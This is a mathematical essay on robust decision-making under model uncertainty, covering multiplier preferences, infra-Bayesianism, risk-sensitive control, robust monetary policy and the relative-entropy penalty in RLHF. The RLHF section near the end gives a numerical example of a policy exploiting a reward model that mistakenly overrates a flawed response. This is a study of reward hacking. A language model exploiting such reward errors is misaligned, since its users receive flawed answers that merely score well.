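The function $c$ is never negative and is zero for at least one model. One can imagine an adversary who picks the model $p$ to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty $c(p)$, which is larger for less plausible models. If $c$ is zero inside $C$ and infinite outside, this is the maxmin rule. If $c(p) = \theta\, D(p \,\|\, q)$ for a reference model $q$, it is the model penalty with weight $\theta$, which has a convenient closed form. As $\theta$ tends to infinity, the adversary's choice approaches $q$ and the agent maximises expected utility under $q$. If two agents have the same utility function, the one with the lower $c$ is more averse to ambiguity.

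Hansen and Sargent point out that the axioms determine only the general shape of the cost function. Someone still has to choose the function itself, as with $C$.

### The same problem as an engineering task

Engineers call the maximisation of $L(a)$ *robust optimisation*. They take $C$ from manufacturing tolerances or a statistical confidence region, and they want a guarantee about performance whether or not anyone dislikes ambiguity.

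If the true model lies in $C$ and the agent values outcomes correctly, then $L(a) \le V^*(a)$ for every action at once. This prevents the optimiser's curse, because $L$ can't overstate the value of the action that maximises it, however many actions the agent compares. If $C$ is a 95% confidence region for the whole model, the bound holds with 95% confidence even for the selected action.

The loss from caution also has a limit. Let $\hat a$ be the robust choice and $a^*$ the action that is truly best. Since $V^*(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$,

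$$V^*(a^*) - V^*(\hat a) \;\le\; V^*(a^*) - L(a^*).$$

The agent loses at most the difference between the best action's true value and the lowest value that any model in its set gives that action. Uncertainty about the other actions, however large, doesn't affect this bound. If the farmer's wetter model is true, rice is best and the bound is 7 − 5 = 2, while the actual loss from planting maize is 1.25.

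In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published robust methods for Markov decision processes, which are sequential problems where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In their methods, $C$ contains alternative transition probabilities. The usual algorithms need $C$ to be rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses the distribution for each step or state independently.

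Hansen and Sargent connect robust choice to Bayesian choice. Under fairly general conditions, the order of maximising and minimising makes no difference, and the robust decision is then also the best decision for a Bayesian with a particular prior, called the worst-case prior. In their example, a statistician sees data and must decide which of two models produced them. If a correct answer is worth the same for either model, the worst-case prior gives each model 50%. If correctly naming the second model is worth only half as much as correctly naming the first, the worst-case prior gives the second model 78%. Because this prior changes with the payoffs, it is better seen as a by-product of the calculation than as a belief. It is still worth inspecting, because a wildly implausible worst-case prior suggests that the agent is guarding against the wrong thing.

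### When all the models may be wrong

A government that sets climate policy may have a dozen climate models and believe that none of them is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate the two doubts that such a government has. They call a model *structured* if the decision maker has substantive reasons for it, such as a scientific theory. All other probability distributions are *unstructured*, and serve only to test how badly things could go if the structured models are off. With $Q$ as the set of structured models, the value of an action is

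$$V(a) = \min_{p}\Big\{ E_p[u(a)] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \Big\},$$

where $c(p,q)$ measures distance and is zero only when $p = q$. An unstructured model therefore costs more the further it lies from the nearest structured one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around $Q$.

If the distance is $\theta$ times relative entropy, the two minimisations can be done in either order. The agent can first let the adversary distort each structured model, with the distance as a penalty, which expresses fear of misspecification. It then takes the lowest of the results, which expresses ambiguity aversion. An infinite $\theta$ removes the fear of misspecification and leaves the plain maxmin rule.

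For the farmer, with the two rainfall models as $Q$, the values are:

| Crop | Equal weights | Maxmin | $\theta = 5$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 6.00 | 5.00 | 2.83 | 0.69 |
| Maize | 5.50 | 5.25 | 5.10 | 4.61 |
| Millet | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

The last figure for maize assumes that the adversary starts from the drier model and lowers the chance of a wet year from 0.5 to about 0.08. This reduces the expected payoff to 4.19, and the relative-entropy penalty for the distortion is 0.42. With this penalty weight, the farmer plants millet, although maize is the better crop under both structured models.

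Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent *misspecification neutral* if it follows the structured models whenever they all rank two actions the same way. Within this family of criteria, only the maxmin agent is neutral. It therefore shows no fear that the whole set is wrong, even though the maxmin rule looks cautious. Whether the farmer should overrule both models depends on why they agree. If both were fitted to the same twenty years of rainfall records, their agreement is weak evidence.

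In an earlier draft with the same title, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) prove that with relative entropy, or a related distance, if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the agent is still willing to bet on the first for the same prize. The farmer with $\theta = 1$ will therefore still bet on a wet year rather than a dry one. The draft also covers a quadratic distance, for which the criterion becomes the lowest value over $Q$ of the mean payoff minus the payoff's variance divided by $2\theta$, as long as improving the payoff never lowers the value of that formula.

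Caution of this kind depends on the size of the stakes. If all the payoffs are divided by five and $\theta$ stays at 1, the farmer goes back to maize, because the options rank the same as they do with the original payoffs and $\theta = 5$. Under the maxmin rule, rescaling the payoffs never changes the choice. To allow for dependence on the stakes, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have to weaken certainty-independence further. Under their version, replacing one constant payment with another in the mixtures being compared leaves their ranking unchanged, but only if the proportions stay the same.

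The belt doesn't cover events that every structured model rules out, because allowing them makes the relative entropy infinite.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The criteria so far take the set of models as given and don't specify how experience should change it. Bayesian agents do learn, but each of their hypotheses describes the environment completely, and their strongest guarantees hold only if one of those hypotheses is true. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) proposes combining this kind of learning with sets of models. A hypothesis in the theory may describe only some properties of the environment and leave the rest open.

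Take an endless sequence of bits. "Every second bit is 0" is a hypothesis of this kind, and it stands for the set of all environments in which every second bit is 0. The agent evaluates a policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $H_i$ by the worst environment in the set, and then averages over hypotheses with ordinary prior weights $\zeta_i$:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \min_{e \in H_i} E_e[u(\pi)].$$

If every set has a single member, this is ordinary Bayesian choice. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the maxmin rule.

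The guarantee can hold even if no hypothesis fully describes the true environment. If the agent's class of hypotheses is learnable and one of the sets contains the true environment, then as the discount factor approaches 1 the agent obtains at least the payoff that the best policy for that set can secure in the set's worst environment. An agent that bets on the bits would eventually win its bets on every second bit. The guarantee doesn't cover its bets on the other bits, even if those bits follow a pattern that a richer class of hypotheses would have captured.

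Requiring learnability rules out some problems. If an adversary chooses a coin's bias once, before the first toss, the agent can learn to predict the tosses well by counting heads. If the adversary can choose a new bias before each toss, past tosses give no information about the next one, and no policy helps.

Updating takes care, because an agent that conditions each environment on what it has seen, and then takes the worst case, can contradict its own plan. In Diffractor and Vanessa's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that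 came up is worth 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The maxmin agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time.

After the coin lands heads, naive updating leaves each answer earning 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent and may abandon its plan. The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned had the coin landed tails, weighted by the chance of tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts gives "tails" a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" a worst case of 0.25, so the agent keeps to its plan. For each environment, it therefore stores a weighted probability distribution and an offset, which is the payoff from branches that didn't happen.

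### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian learner

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first implementation in a 2026 workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown reward probabilities. They first gave the agent hypotheses with a single member each, and in four environments it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

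Next they let the reward probabilities of two arms change at every step by an unknown mechanism, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst it gets 0.3 less per step than the better arm would give, compared with 0.5 less for an agent that always pulls the first arm. This is a weak test because the classical agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, since it would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards.

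In the third bandit, which is more informative, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-looking arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but evaluates each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world, risky or not. The Bayesian agents assign a definite probability to the risky world. The table gives results for the versions of these agents that always take the arm with the highest current value. Regret here is relative to an agent that knows everything.

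| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. The agent's median regret with Thompson sampling was 595.2.

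In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian agent's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in these worlds, so the median corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent almost never pulls the better arm, to avoid a trap that is almost always absent.

The Bayesian failure also depends on the choice of prior. The regrets imply that each pull of the trap triggers the loss with probability 1%. An agent that has found the better-looking arm and puts probability $x$ on the risky world then expects $0.7 - 10x$ from that arm, against 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the trap once $x$ exceeds 4%. A prior of 5% instead of 1% would have made the Bayesian agent cautious from the start, without any new theory. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing anyone to choose that prior.

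Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose optimally, but it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result doesn't show how it performs when its models are wrong. None of the experiments includes an agent from robust reinforcement learning, which would be the obvious comparison. The implementation handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing states, so we don't yet know whether the method works at a useful scale.

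### Paralysis and the meteor

A common complaint about worst-case choice is that the worst case is always awful. A reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's post gave the example of a gambler at a bandit machine who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. If the gambler's set of models includes one in which the meteor hits, every action has the same worst case, death, and the maxmin rule can't choose between them.

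The reply uses a prior that gives 95% to "the machine works normally" and 5% to "anything could happen, including the meteor". The second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent plays the machine as if the meteor didn't exist. The same is true of a meteor that makes everything wonderful forever.

Another reader objected that a doomed agent still has better and worse options, and that a maxmin agent would spend a lot of time on tearful goodbyes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that playing is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, and that goodbyes are worth 2 either way. A maxmin agent that doesn't assign the meteor a probability compares the worst cases, 0 and 2, and says goodbye. The reply concedes this case. But if the meteor hypothesis has a prior weight of 5%, playing has an expected value of 9.5, and the agent will take only precautions that sacrifice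 very little, such as calling its parents.

This reply works, but somebody has to supply the 5%, which is the kind of judgement the maxmin rule was supposed to spare the agent. A rough bound is often enough. The rule favours the goodbyes only if the set contains a model in which the meteor's probability is above 80%, and basic knowledge of meteors is enough to exclude such a model. Paralysis therefore results more from a badly chosen set than from the rule. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) makes the general point that if the set of possible misspecifications is too large, little of value can be said about the decision.

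The agent can also use a different rule, *minimax regret*, which compares each action with the best action under the same model and minimises the largest shortfall. Playing falls short by at most 2 (if the meteor comes) and saying goodbye by as much as 8, so the agent plays. This rule needs no prior, but adding a third option can reverse the agent's ranking of the first two, even if the agent never takes the third.

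### When the set itself is wrong

The guarantee of robust optimisation holds only if the truth lies in $C$. If the real chance of a wet year is 0.4, the farmer who planted maize for its guaranteed average of 5.25 gets 5.00 on average. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are easier to satisfy than complete descriptions because they can leave parts of the environment unspecified, as "every second bit is 0" does with the other bits. But the true environment still has to satisfy one of the hypotheses. In the bandit with shifting probabilities, the agent's guarantee of 0.4 would no longer hold if the second arm's probability could fall to 0.2.

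Making the set larger until it surely contains the truth leads back to the meteor. A cost on models handles the problem better, because its guarantee weakens gradually. From the definition of variational preferences, for every model $p$, inside or outside any set,

$$E_p[u(a)] \;\ge\; V(a) - c(p).$$

With $\theta = 5$ the farmer values maize at 5.10. If the true chance is 0.4, its relative entropy with respect to the drier model is 0.020, so the guaranteed payoff is 5.10 − 5 × 0.020, or just under 5.00, and the actual payoff is 5.00. If the true chance is 0.2, the guarantee falls to 4.13 and the farmer gets 4.50. The inequality holds whatever the true chance is, but the farmer needs some idea of how far it is from the drier model to know how much the guarantee is worth.

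## A relative-entropy penalty on the model and the caution it produces

In the farmer's problem, an imagined adversary could make the rainfall model worse but had to pay θ for each unit of relative entropy. With a single reference model $q$, and a payoff $u(s)$ in state $s$, this rule gives an action the value

$$V = \min_p \Big\{ \sum_s p(s)\,u(s) + \theta\, D(p \,\|\, q) \Big\}.$$

Hansen and Sargent introduced the rule to economics in 2001, and economists say an agent who uses it has *multiplier preferences*. The minimum is over every possible distribution, but it has a short formula.

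### The worst-case model

The adversary chooses the probabilities $p(s)$, which must add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $p(s)$ to zero gives

$$u(s) + \theta \ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)} + \theta + \lambda = 0 .$$

Since θ and λ are the same in every state, $p(s)$ must be proportional to $q(s)\,e^{-u(s)/\theta}$. Dividing by the sum over all states turns this into a probability distribution:

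$$p^*(s) = \frac{q(s)\, e^{-u(s)/\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s q(s)\, e^{-u(s)/\theta} = E_q\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big].$$

The worst-case model thus multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential factor that gives bad outcomes more weight, an operation statisticians call exponential tilting.

To confirm that $p^*$ is the minimum, take logarithms in its definition and solve for the payoff, which gives $u(s) = \theta \ln \frac{q(s)}{p^*(s)} - \theta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives, for any model $p$,

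$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s) + \theta D(p \,\|\, q) = \theta D(p \,\|\, p^*) - \theta \ln Z .$$

The term $\theta D(p \,\|\, p^*)$ is never negative and vanishes only at $p = p^*$. Hence

$$V = -\theta \ln E_q\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big].$$

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 7. The agent can also take a safe 4, which keeps the value 4 at every θ because the adversary can't lower a certain payoff. The gamble's value changes with θ as follows:

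| θ | Feared chance of loss | Expected payoff under the worst-case model | Penalty paid | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.10 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 4.95 | 1.10 | 6.05 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −10.72 | 10.04 | −0.68 |

The agent prefers the safe option once θ falls below about 19.9. The feared odds of a loss are the reference odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by $e^{30/\theta}$, where 30 is the gap between the two payoffs, so the feared chance of a loss rises quickly as θ falls from 20 to 10.

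When θ is large, the value is close to $m - v/(2\theta)$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the payoff under $q$, and it approaches the mean as θ tends to infinity. As θ tends to zero, the value approaches the worst payoff that has positive probability under $q$. The adversary can always make that outcome certain by incurring a penalty of $\theta \ln(1/q_w)$, where $q_w$ is the outcome's probability under $q$, so the value is at most the worst payoff plus this penalty.

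Because the penalty is logarithmic, the adversary can make a one-in-a-million disaster certain for a penalty of only 13.8θ. A gamble that pays 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of −1,000 has a mean of 9.999, but at θ = 20 its value is −724. An agent with the same θ would just about accept the original gamble, with its 10% chance of losing 20.

If the payoff is normally distributed, the formula $V = m - v/(2\theta)$ is exact. The worst-case payoff is then also normal with the same variance, but its mean is $m - v/\theta$, and the adversary's penalty makes up for half of that drop. For other distributions the formula can mislead. At θ = 10 it gives 2.95 for the gamble, but the true value is −0.68. A gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.9 and 34 with probability 0.1 has the same mean and variance, so the formula gives 2.95 again, but the true value is 5.00. The penalty lowers the value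 more for a small chance of a large loss than for a small chance of a large gain.

In *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, Christensen (2019) estimated a worst-case model of the economy, using a reference model that mixes several forecasting models. The worst-case model has more probability on low consumption growth than the reference model does, and its left tail is much fatter in bad times than in good ones. In the linear models with normal shocks that economists usually use here, the distortion between the reference and worst-case models is often the same in good times and bad.

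### A price or a budget

Instead of charging the adversary a price, one can give it a fixed budget η of relative entropy. The value of an action is then

$$K(\eta) = \min_{D(p \| q) \le \eta} E_p[u].$$

Strzalecki (2011) points out in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that *constraint preferences* are a special case of the maxmin rule, in which the set of models contains every model whose relative entropy with respect to the reference model is at most η. Economists mostly use a relative-entropy penalty instead of this limit because it makes the calculations easier.

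Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show how the best attainable values under the two rules are related:

$$V(\theta) = \min_{\eta \ge 0}\{K(\eta) + \theta\eta\}, \qquad K(\eta) = \max_{\theta \ge 0}\{V(\theta) - \theta\eta\}.$$

The equation for $V$ holds only if the result is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first. θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, hence the name "multiplier preferences".

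A penalty and a budget can produce the same worst-case model and still lead to different choices. At θ = 20, the adversary in the gamble uses a relative entropy of 0.20. With a budget of 0.20 it would choose the same worst-case model, but the agent would value the gamble at 0.03, because no penalty is added back. The agent with the penalty therefore takes the gamble, while the agent with the budget takes the safe 4. Any budget above 0.044 makes the agent refuse the gamble, since the adversary can then double the chance of a loss to 0.2.

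The rules do lead to the same action in the following problem, but only when the penalty weight θ and the limit on relative entropy match. An investor buys an amount $x$ at a cost of $x^2/2$, and each unit returns a normally distributed amount with mean 1 and variance 1. With θ = 1, the investor buys 0.5. The adversary lowers the mean return from 1 to 0.5, which takes a relative entropy of 0.125. An investor who faces an adversary limited to that relative entropy also buys 0.5.

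If the mean return doubles to 2, the investor who penalises relative entropy buys 1 and the investor who caps it buys 1.5. If the mean return drops to 0.4 instead, the first buys 0.2 and the second buys nothing. A cap lets the adversary lower the mean return by the same amount however little the investor buys, so a mean return below that amount isn't worth any investment. Under a penalty, the adversary distorts the model very little when the purchase is small. This fits Christensen's description of the two kinds of preferences, which can't be told apart from the choices made in a given problem but rank plans differently.

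Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, suggest choosing θ or η by considering how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model.

### Distrust of the model or dislike of risk

Since $V$ falls whenever $E_q[e^{-u/\theta}]$ rises, an agent with multiplier preferences ranks actions in the same order as an agent that maximises $E_q[-e^{-u/\theta}]$. The second agent trusts $q$ completely and is only more risk-averse than $u$ alone would imply.

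Control engineers studied this exponential objective as *risk-sensitive control* long before economists took up robustness. Hansen and colleagues credit Jacobson, in 1973, and Peter Whittle, in 1981, with discovering that the best risk-sensitive rule can also be found by solving a game against a penalised adversary, whom Whittle called the "phantom other". Engineers can therefore use whichever version is easier to compute.

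The equivalence also means that someone who sees an agent turn down the gamble can't tell whether it distrusted the odds or disliked the risk. Christensen similarly proves that, for choices over time, even an observer who knows the worst-case model completely can't infer both the reference model and the agent's preferences from its behaviour.

Strzalecki avoids this problem by using bets whose probabilities are known. Suppose that winning a bet in Ellsberg's experiment is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. A bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls is worth 5 at every θ, because the adversary can only change probabilities that the agent had to estimate. If the agent's best guess for the other urn is also one half, a bet on that urn is worth 4.38 at θ = 20 and 2.83 at θ = 5. An agent that disliked only risk would value the two bets equally. An experimenter can therefore estimate θ by asking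 people what sure amount they would accept in place of each bet. The experimenter first works out their attitude to risk from the answer for the known urn, then θ from the difference between the two answers.

Strzalecki also shows that, if at least three separate events matter to the agent, it has multiplier preferences exactly when it satisfies the axioms of variational preferences, a technical continuity condition and Savage's *sure-thing principle*. This principle says that if two actions have the same payoffs outside some event, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what those shared payoffs are. Multiplier preferences obey it because $Z$ is a sum with one term for each state, so the terms that two actions share do not affect which sum is larger.

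The maxmin rule can violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose state A has probability one third, and B and C share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. A bet on A has a guaranteed one-third chance of winning and a bet on B has no guaranteed chance, so the maxmin agent bets on A. If both bets also win in state C, the guaranteed chance is still one third for "A or C" but two thirds for "B or C", so the agent switches to the second bet. Ellsberg also proposed a bet of this form, and many people switch in the same way. A multiplier agent that estimates all three probabilities never makes this switch.

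The core of Strzalecki's proof shows why the exponential appears. Together with the other axioms, the sure-thing principle implies that the agent ranks actions by $E_q[\varphi(u)]$ for some increasing function φ. The axioms of variational preferences imply that adding the same amount of utility in every state never changes the ranking. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy both requirements. So relative entropy is the only measure of distance between models that lets an agent with variational preferences fear misspecification and still obey the sure-thing principle. This is a better reason to use relative entropy than convenience, but it will not persuade those who think the people who switch in Ellsberg's experiment are reasonable.

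### When no finite value exists

The gamble has only two outcomes, so its value is finite at every positive θ. When losses are unbounded, a small θ can give every action a value of minus infinity.

*Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a set of lecture notes that follows a book by Whittle, has a simple example. An object is a distance $x$ from its target. The controller moves it by $a$ towards the target, and then a normally distributed disturbance $w$ with mean 0 and variance Σ pushes it around. The controller minimises a cost with two parts, one for the effort and one for the remaining distance:

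$$\tfrac12\big[R a^2 + S(x - a + w)^2\big].$$

An adversary that shifts the disturbance by a large amount $w$ adds about $Sw^2/2$ to the cost and pays a penalty of $\theta w^2/(2\Sigma)$. If θ is greater than $S\Sigma$, the penalty grows faster than the added cost, so the adversary chooses a finite shift. Otherwise the expected exponential of the cost is infinite whatever the controller does, a condition Whittle called "neurotic breakdown". The lecture slides *Linear exponential quadratic regulator* describe the same breakdown in problems with many steps, where too much risk aversion makes the cost infinite for every policy.

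*Risk Sensitive Utility* puts the breakdown at too low a value of θ, $\theta = SR\Sigma/(S+R)$, where the formula for the best move goes to infinity. If $R$, $S$ and Σ are all 1, the formula gives finite moves for θ between 0.5 and 1, but the objective it is supposed to minimise is already infinite there.

The value of θ at which the rule breaks down depends on the tail of the losses. If losses follow an exponential distribution, θ must exceed their mean for $E_q[e^{-u/\theta}]$ to be finite. If they follow a power law, the expectation is infinite at every finite θ, and the rule can't rank actions exposed to them. An agent with heavy-tailed losses has to bound its payoffs or replace relative entropy with another measure of distance.

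### Events the reference model rules out

If the reference model gives the loss in the gamble zero probability, the adversary can't include it without incurring an infinite penalty, so the gamble is worth 10 at every θ. If the reference model gives the loss a probability of one in a thousand, the gamble is worth 9.81 at θ = 10 and −6.19 at θ = 2. Lowering θ puts more weight on bad outcomes already in the model, but it never adds new ones. To guard against an omitted outcome, somebody has to think of it and give it some probability in the reference model.

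The restriction is more severe in continuous time. Hansen and colleagues work with diffusions, random paths that have a drift (their average direction) and a volatility (the size of their fluctuations). Anyone who observes such a path continuously, even briefly, can calculate its volatility exactly. A path with a different volatility would therefore be impossible under the reference model, so the adversary can change the drift but not the volatility. This formulation does not protect an investor who worries that markets are more volatile than the model implies. In a one-step problem, the adversary can change the variance too. In the example of the moving object, with $R$, $S$ and Σ all equal to 1 and θ = 2, it doubles the variance of the disturbance and shifts its mean.

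### Robust rules that react more strongly

People often assume that an agent with doubts about its model will do less. In monetary policy the idea goes back to William Brainard, who argued in 1967 that a policymaker unsure of a policy's effects should use that policy less than one who is certain of them. In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) call this advice wise in general but argue that it biases central banks towards caution. Hansen and Sargent also think it is sometimes a mistake to treat uncertainty as a reason for passivity.

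The moving object is a counterexample. A controller that trusts its model moves the object by $Sx/(S+R)$. The robust controller moves it by

$$a = \frac{S x}{S + R - SR\Sigma/\theta},$$

which is further. The adversary pushes the object away from the target on whichever side it has been left, and the damage grows with the remaining distance. Correcting more of the error now is the way to limit that damage.

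Brainard's problem leads to the opposite result. Suppose an intended move of $a$ shifts the object by $ba$, where $b$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and the loss is half the squared remaining distance. An error in $b$ does more harm when the move is larger, so a robust controller moves less. The table gives the best moves for an object at distance 1. The disturbance case sets $R$, $S$ and Σ to 1, and the figures for an uncertain effect are calculated for this example.

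| θ | Uncertain disturbance | Uncertain effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The controllers use the same penalty and start from the same move, but doubt makes one bolder and the other more timid.

Doubt can also leave the action unchanged. In an example from Hansen and Sargent, a forecaster predicts a quantity that equals a known number plus a normal shock, and the loss is half the squared error. The best robust forecast is the known number at every θ for which the problem has a solution. If the shock has variance 1, the expected loss is 0.50 under the reference model, and at θ = 2 the robust assessment raises it to 0.69. The forecaster expects to be less accurate but makes the same prediction. This result depends heavily on the shock being normal, since the adversary would distort an asymmetric shock more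 in one direction.

Results in research on monetary policy vary in the same way. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, looked for interest-rate rules that would perform well even if a two-equation model of the American economy were somewhat wrong. In most cases, the robust rules reacted more strongly than the rule that was best when the model was right, but the results depended heavily on how they described the possible errors. Giannoni, in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, also found that robust policy was likely to raise interest rates more in response to inflation.

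Barlevy (2009, *Policymaking under uncertainty*) thinks early findings of this kind may explain why some central bankers were unenthusiastic about robust control, since they had learnt the opposite from Brainard. He argues that robust control doesn't generally lead to aggressive policy, and the table's column for an uncertain effect supports this.

A central bank has to estimate potential output, the level of production the economy can sustain without rising inflation, and writers disagree about how it should respond when the estimate is uncertain. Money and Banking's *Living with uncertainty* recommends a policy that reacts little to unreliable estimates. In SUERF's *Optimal robust monetary policy with parameters and output gap uncertainty*, more uncertainty about potential output makes the robust policy react more strongly. The recommendations address different dangers. Reacting strongly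 to a bad estimate feeds its error into the economy, but a bank that fears inflation could go further than its model predicts has a reason to suppress it early.

Money and Banking makes an exception for uncertainty about how long shocks last, by the same reasoning as for the moving object. Suppose that next year's excess inflation will be ρ times whatever remains of this year's, and that the central bank doubts its estimate of ρ. Unlike an error in $b$, which multiplies the bank's action, an error in ρ multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves in place. Waiting to learn ρ more precisely would leave more inflation in place, which would magnify the effect of any remaining error. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, estimated a model of the euro area and concluded that central banks should raise interest rates earlier when they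 are highly uncertain about the dynamics of wages, profits and prices.

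## A relative-entropy penalty on the policy and what it protects against

A central bank doubts what its actions will lead to. When a developer trains a language model on human judgements, the outcome is the model's answer itself, so only the answer's score is in doubt. Developers also use relative entropy to deal with this doubt, but they apply it to the policy, penalising the model for answering differently than it did before this training.

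In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and training then optimises the language model against it. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the language model gives response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the proxy reward. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same language model before this stage of training. The objective is

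$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

### The optimal policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the policy that maximises this objective. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

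$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The last term is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum and the optimal value is $\beta \ln Z$. The same exponential tilting produced the worst-case model, but here the sign is reversed, so high rewards gain weight instead of bad outcomes.

Suppose the reference policy gives a flawed response with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores every ordinary response at 1 but mistakenly scores the flawed one at 10. Tilting multiplies the odds of the flawed response, initially 1 to 999, by $e^{9/\beta}$, which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and 90 at β = 2. The last column of the table uses assumed true values of 0 for the flawed response and 1 for each ordinary response.

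| β | Probability of the flawed response | Expected proxy reward | Relative entropy | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99998 | 10.00 | 6.91 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 9.01 | 5.80 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.74 | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.05 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| ∞ | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.00 |

The policy changes abruptly as β falls. The flawed response becomes more likely than not once β is below about 1.3, so a developer who sets β a little too low gets a policy that is wrong most of the time. The penalty for giving the flawed response every time is only 6.9β, because it grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity under the reference policy. If the reference policy never gives a response, the penalty for choosing it is infinite, and no score can make up for that.

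The penalty is also much larger for adding new behaviour than for dropping some of the reference policy's behaviour. A policy that drops actions making up half the reference policy's probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, incurs a penalty of only 0.69β.

### The hidden adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that an agent with this objective behaves as if it were playing against an imaginary opponent who lowers its rewards. The result follows from the formula for $J(\pi)$, which implies that no policy can score more than $\beta \ln Z$. That holds for any reward function, so it also holds if we replace $r$ with an arbitrary function $\Delta$:

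$$E_\pi[\Delta] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

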